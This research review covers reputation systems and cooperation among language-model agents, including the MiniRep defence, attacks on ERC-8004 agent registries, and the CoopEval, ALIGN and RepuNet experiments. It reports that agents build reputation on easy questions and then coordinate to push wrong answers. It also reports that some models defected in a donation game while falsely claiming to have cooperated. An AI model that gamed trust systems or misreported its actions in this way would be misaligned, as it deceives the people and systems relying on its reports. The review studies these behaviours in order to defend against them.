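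When several language-model agents answer the same question, a system can give more weight to those that did well before. An agent can exploit this by building up a reputation on easy questions and then using it to get a wrong answer accepted. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three malicious agents propose the same wrong answer to a geometry problem and seven honest agents propose the correct one. If each malicious agent has earned a weight of 3 and each honest agent a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 9 to 7.

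MiniRep adjusts each agent's historical weight according to its current answer. It measures how far the answer agrees with the others, and a small language model separately assesses whether the answer is correct. Another component checks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, so ten copies do not count as ten independent answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three collections. The tests covered seven kinds of attack, such as coordinating on wrong answers and behaving well before turning malicious. For each measure, the table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, including EigenTrust and the beta reputation system.

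| Task | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions, exact matches | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

In mathematics, MiniRep's lead is about the same with and without an attack, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from recognising correct answers better, and less from resisting manipulation. Against agents that first built up a reputation, it beat the best rival by at most three points in five of eight programming conditions and tied in two.

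The tests also relied on conditions that an open system may lack. The malicious agents were always a minority with permanent names, and MiniRep had information about which agents shared a model. The agents did not debate, so the tests did not show whether a malicious agent could persuade the honest ones.

### Public registries

MiniRep's limit on copies depends on a record of which model each agent uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a registry could provide this record, and cite ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents. A registry that only repeats what owners declare would not be enough, because an attacker could declare a different model for each copy.

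The blockchain protects feedback in ERC-8004's reputation registry from being changed later, but it does not establish that the feedback was true, and little of the feedback comes with evidence of a real transaction.

Anyone can create blockchain addresses for almost nothing, so an owner can pose as a hundred satisfied clients. Requiring proof of payment would help only a little, because the owner could pay itself and lose only the transaction fees. A client that averages all the feedback uses a symmetric function, which has the weakness that Cheng and Friedman identified. Starting from reviewers the client has reason to trust would work better, but a client new to the market may not know any.

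### What the defences cost

| Distortion | Defence | Condition or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New names | Dues from newcomers | About 5% of the gains from cooperation if a tenth of players leave each round |
| New names | One certificate per owner | A trusted party has to verify owners |
| Fake identities | PathRank | Needs a trusted starting point and ignores most recommendations |
| False reports | Discarding outliers | Most witnesses have to be honest |
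| Careless or timid reports | Peer prediction | The site needs accurate statistics, and raters must not coordinate |
| Claims nobody can check | Penalty above a complaint threshold | Small lies go unpunished |

Most of these defences rely on identities being scarce. An attacker with unlimited free identities can outvote honest witnesses, coordinate its reports and abandon any identity that gets caught. A marketplace that can implement only one defence should therefore probably limit how many identities an owner can have.

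Christiano (2016) argues in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* that many existing systems are safe only because their designers keep the algorithm secret, avoid high stakes or use outside information to spot malicious users. He proposes a protocol that provably limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do, under very pessimistic assumptions. The guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes, so nobody has to decide which group's ratings are correct.

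Honest users still lose something while the system learns whom they can rely on. In the worst case, the loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions and does not depend on how many users there are. If it grew with the square root of the number of interactions, for example, a user would lose the equivalent of 10 of its first 100 interactions, but only 100 of its first 10,000. Such a guarantee is most useful to agents that stay in a market for a long time.

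## Which kind of reputation information makes agents cooperate?

A reputation system is worth defending against manipulation only if agents act on the information it provides. Several recent experiments test whether language-model agents do so in games where each agent is tempted to cheat, although all would gain from cooperating. The experiments differ in what an agent learns about its partner. It may see the partner's past actions, a score, or other agents' comments, or it may keep the same partner and rely on its own experience.

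### Meeting again or reading a record

The most direct comparison comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They used four games.

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each of two agents can pay 1 point to give the other 2.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its price plus 2, and the other earns the same low price minus 2.
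- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to hand over more money. Its partner decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns.
- **Public goods game.** Three agents each decide whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games.

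In the repetition condition, the same agents kept playing together and saw their last three rounds. In the two reputation conditions, agents got new partners at random every round. With simple records, an agent saw what had happened in its partner's last three rounds. With richer records, it also saw the records of its partner's past partners, and of their past partners. The instructions gave each round an 80% chance of being followed by another. The researchers ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight to match that probability.

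The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects (refuses to cooperate) and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Game | Single round | Repetition | Simple records | Richer records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
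| Public goods game | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Repetition worked much better than either kind of reputation in every game. In the traveler's dilemma, records did not help. Tewolde and colleagues also tried binding contracts, in which agents pay one another for cooperating, and these averaged 80%.

### Why records worked less well

Weak incentives do not explain the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner gains 1 point. If later partners defect in response for as long as the record shows the defection, the agent loses 1 point in each of the next three rounds. Weighted by the chance that each round takes place, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. This is more than the 1 point gained, so cooperating should earn the agent more points overall.

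This calculation assumes that agents with a clean record are treated well, which was not reliably true. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in that round than with agents that had no history. Tewolde and colleagues occasionally found reasoning about reciprocity in the repetition condition but found none in the reputation condition, where 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players.

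The finding about cooperative partners is weaker than it appears, because agents lack a history only in the first round. Comparing them with partners that have a record of cooperating therefore also compares the first round with later ones. In later rounds, a model may have already met several defectors, and a partner that cooperated last time may have defected the time before. Researchers could remove this problem by giving models invented records in the first round, some blank, some showing three acts of cooperation and some showing three defections.

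Changing partners also makes each agent more likely to meet a defector. If a third of the agents in a large group always defect, an agent with one permanent partner has a 33% chance of being paired with a defector, while an agent that changes partners every round has a 70% chance of meeting at least one within three rounds. If it retaliates, its own defection counts against it with later partners, as under image scoring. These problems can start immediately. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected 50% to 100% of the time.

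Richer records did slightly worse, although they should help with this problem because they can show whether a defection was retaliation. This suggests that the models had trouble using the extra information, though Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the way they presented it may be the cause. Almost two thirds of the drop came from the trust game, and the differences in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma were small enough that they could be due to chance. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also tended to work better when the records covered fewer rounds.

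In those tests, reputation also worked better when the game was less likely to continue. This seems to contradict the theory, because agents then have less reason to protect a good name. The way the researchers averaged the rounds may explain part of the result. They weighted each round by the chance that the game would reach it, so the first round counts for about 30% of the result when the continuation probability is 0.7 and only 10% when it is 0.9. If cooperation declines after the first round, the game less likely to continue will get a better result even if the agents behave identically in both.

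A fifth game was a stag hunt, in which an agent does best by cooperating as long as its partner cooperates too, so it mainly needs reassurance about its partner. Agents earned an average of 3.67 points out of 5 in a single round, 4.79 with repetition, 4.96 with simple records and 4.89 with richer ones. This suggests that records were good at reassuring agents about their partners but much less effective at deterring them from cheating.

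The experiment cannot fully confirm this, because it has no condition in which agents play many rounds with changing partners and see no records. Some of the improvement from 7% to 32% may therefore come from playing more than once. It is also unclear how well reputation would work after models compete with each other. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, the gain under repetition rose from 59% to 99% of the possible gain. They could not run the same simulation for reputation, because the simulation requires the payoff of each match-up, and agents in the reputation conditions met a changing mixture of models.

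### Gossip among strangers

Zhu and colleagues got much better results from reputation with their ALIGN system. Nine agents played 36 rounds of a donation game with gossip, in which no pair met twice. A donor could give up 1 unit for the recipient to gain 5. The recipient wrote each public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and adding a short comment. The instructions described each agent as self-interested and the game as having no fixed end.

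The researchers also replaced each gossip message with a single digit, 1 or 0, to test whether the wording matters. In one version nobody told the agents what the digits meant, and in the other all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. The table shows how often donors cooperated.

| Model | No messages | Digits, no agreed meaning | Digits, agreed meaning | Gossip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
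| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 87% | 100% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 20% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 10% | 81% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 3% | 56% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 19% | 36% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 26% | 47% | 60% |
| Average | 6% | 43% | 77% | 86% |

This experiment matched agents in the same way with and without messages, a control that CoopEval lacks, so there is little doubt that the messages caused the cooperation. The agents never chose their partners or met the same one twice.

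In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, average cooperation with digits rose from 43% to 77% when the models agreed on what the digits meant. Four models still cooperated less with digits than with gossip, so the paper concludes that digits cannot fully replace gossip. But these differences were much smaller, and none is clearly larger than chance would produce, because each figure is an average of only five runs that often differed widely. Language may help mainly because models already know from their training that praise is good and criticism is bad.

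Cooperation also depended on how much future rounds mattered. When the game had a known last round, six of the eight models cooperated 2% of the time or less despite the gossip, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated 96% of the time and LLaMA 54%. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated in every round with a discount factor of 0.99, in 80% of rounds with 0.5 and in none with 0.1. This fits the theoretical minimum discount factor for cooperation, c/b, which was 0.2 here. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in every round even at 0.1, so the future value of a good reputation seems to have little effect on its behaviour.

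Some models needed help to cooperate. In the main tests, agents received a short explanation of how to reason about equilibria. Removing it made little difference on average in the donation game, but it cut Kimi-K2's cooperation from 70% to 14% in a prisoner's dilemma with gossip. Without a step for reflecting on earlier rounds, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating altogether in the donation game.

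Another variation let donors publish their own accounts of their actions. Average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%, and Qwen3, Kimi-K2 and LLaMA often defected while claiming to have cooperated. Zhu and colleagues present this test as a sign of robustness, which is fair for the other five models, but some agents evidently behave worse when they can dispute a bad report.

Gossip also improved trade in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, which used the payoffs from Mailath and Samuelson's product game. Averaged over the eight models, the share of high-quality goods rose from 20% to 68%, and the share of customized orders, which require trust in the seller, rose from 12% to 46%. Buyers' trust increased less than product quality. With Kimi-K2, for example, 99% of goods were high quality, but buyers ordered the customized product only 38% of the time.

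The instructions may have contributed to these effects. In the market, sellers in the gossip condition read that every message would be permanent and visible to all future buyers, and that it might affect how others treated them. Sellers without gossip read that nobody would broadcast anything. A model could respond to these instructions without paying attention to any particular message.

### Learning agents and the choice of partner

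Before experiments with language models became common, researchers studied these questions with reinforcement-learning agents, which start with no information about what a reputation means. Early results suggested that reputation alone might not produce cooperation. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes an experiment in which learning agents failed to cooperate even though a central scheme gave each of them a reputation. In another experiment, by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents could choose partners based on each candidate's most recent action, and cooperation emerged.

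Dasgupta and Musolesi added punishment. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. All five could see an accurate score for every agent. An agent's score rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In some versions, agents used the scores to choose a partner at the start of each episode, and the chosen agent could not refuse.

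The public score alone did not produce cooperation. Adding partner choice and punishment did not produce it either when punishing a defector left the punisher 3 points worse off, and the agents never learned to punish. When punishing a defector earned the punisher a net 2 points, cooperation emerged in every version, with or without partner choice. Partner choice raised cooperation somewhat when agents could punish only their own partners, but it slightly slowed learning when bystanders could punish too.

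These results seem to conflict with those of Anastassacos and colleagues, whose agents needed only partner choice. One reason may be the type of score. Dasgupta and Musolesi's score adds up everything an agent has done, so after hundreds of rounds one more act hardly changes it. If the score depends on the latest act instead, a single act can change it completely, which gives an agent an immediate reason to cooperate. Punishment also made learning harder in the later experiment, since agents lost points whenever they punished a cooperator.

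The agents did learn to use the scores. By the end, they chose cooperators as partners almost every time, whatever form of punishment was available. They evidently learned whom to prefer more easily than they learned to change their own behaviour to become the preferred partner.

### Dropping bad partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines partner choice with language in a system called RepuNet. After each meeting, an agent writes a short description of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. Conte and Paolucci would call this an image, since it is the agent's own opinion. The agent also writes down how it thinks others see it. It can then gossip to another agent of its choice, which judges how credible the gossip is. Finally, the first agent decides whether to keep its partner for future rounds.

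The main tests used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers described ten as rational and self-interested, and the other ten as altruistic and cooperative. They also tested a programme in which residents could volunteer to save electricity, and an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise about sharing the returns. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end, averaged over five runs.

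| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, gossip added little once agents kept their own scores. This is consistent with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose agents could learn about a new partner only from others. RepuNet's agents could learn about partners first-hand and stay with those they liked, so their situation was closer to repeated interaction with the same partners. About 90% of the gossip in the electricity programme was also positive, which would have limited its use as a warning.

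Altruistic agents alone did not sustain cooperation. Without the system, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 9% although half the agents were supposed to be altruists, so most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating too. With the system, cooperation was too common to come from the altruists alone, unless the self-interested agents played far fewer games. The altruists may still have been necessary, since they gave the other agents partners worth keeping. Ren and colleagues did not test a group of only self-interested agents.

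It is also unclear which part of RepuNet made the agents cooperate. Removing reputation took away both each agent's opinions of its partners and its written account of how others saw it. An agent that has just described itself as trustworthy may cooperate to stay consistent with the description, even if it cannot choose its partners. Removing only the self-descriptions could test this.

The effect appeared with more than one model. In the prisoner's dilemma, the system raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, these groups had the same mixture of personalities.

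In an earlier study, Vallinder and Hughes let language models play the donation game over several generations. Cooperation could emerge even though the game had a known end, but Zhu and colleagues note that this depended on favourable initial conditions.

### What differs between the experiments

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the share of the possible gain equals the cooperation rate, so the three studies of language models can be compared roughly.

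| | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partners | New at random each round | New each round, never the same twice | Agents keep or drop them |
| Information | Partner's last three rounds | All gossip so far | Own scores and gossip |
| Group | Six different models, all self-interested | One model, all self-interested | One model, half altruistic |
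| Benefit of cooperation for each point it costs | 2 | 5 | Depends on the partner's choice |
| Cooperation without reputation | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Cooperation with reputation | 41% | 86% | 93% |

Partner choice cannot be essential, because ALIGN worked without it. Open-ended comments do not seem essential either, because digits with an agreed meaning achieved 77%. The short expected length of the games in CoopEval cannot be the whole explanation, because repetition worked well in games of the same length.

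The payoffs are a more likely cause. By the condition q > c/b, donors need to know a recipient's label more than half the time when cooperation produces 2 points for each point the donor gives up, as in CoopEval, but only more than a fifth of the time when it produces 5. The type of game matters too. When Zhu and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with the same benefit of 5, gossip produced 65% cooperation on average, closer to CoopEval's 41%.

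The mix of models could matter just as much. Copies of one model tend to interpret a record the same way, which gives them something like the shared labels that most rules of indirect reciprocity need. Six different models may interpret the same defection differently, in which case an agent cannot predict how its next partner will judge it.

One experiment could separate most of these causes. It would use CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma and give agents one of five kinds of information about each new partner:

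- nothing
- the partner's last three acts
- a digit with an agreed meaning
- gossip
- the last three acts of an unrelated agent, presented as the partner's

Each of these would run with and without the right to refuse a partner, in groups of copies and in mixed groups, and with benefits of 2 and 5, for a total of 40 conditions. With 12 agents, 15 rounds and five runs, each condition would take 900 decisions, so the experiment would need 36,000 if the groups of copies used only one model. Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions.

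If false records produced as much cooperation as true ones, agents would be responding to the idea of being watched, not to what they learned about their partners. If the right to refuse a partner helped only in mixed groups, it would probably work by letting cooperative agents avoid uncooperative ones. If mixed groups cooperated much less than groups of copies of the same agent, whatever information they had, designers should focus more on getting agents to agree on what a record means than on adding detail to it.

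All three studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the results varied greatly between models. Newer models may be better at using long records. They may also be better at detecting when a good reputation is not worth protecting, as the reasoning models did when Zhu and colleagues announced a last round.
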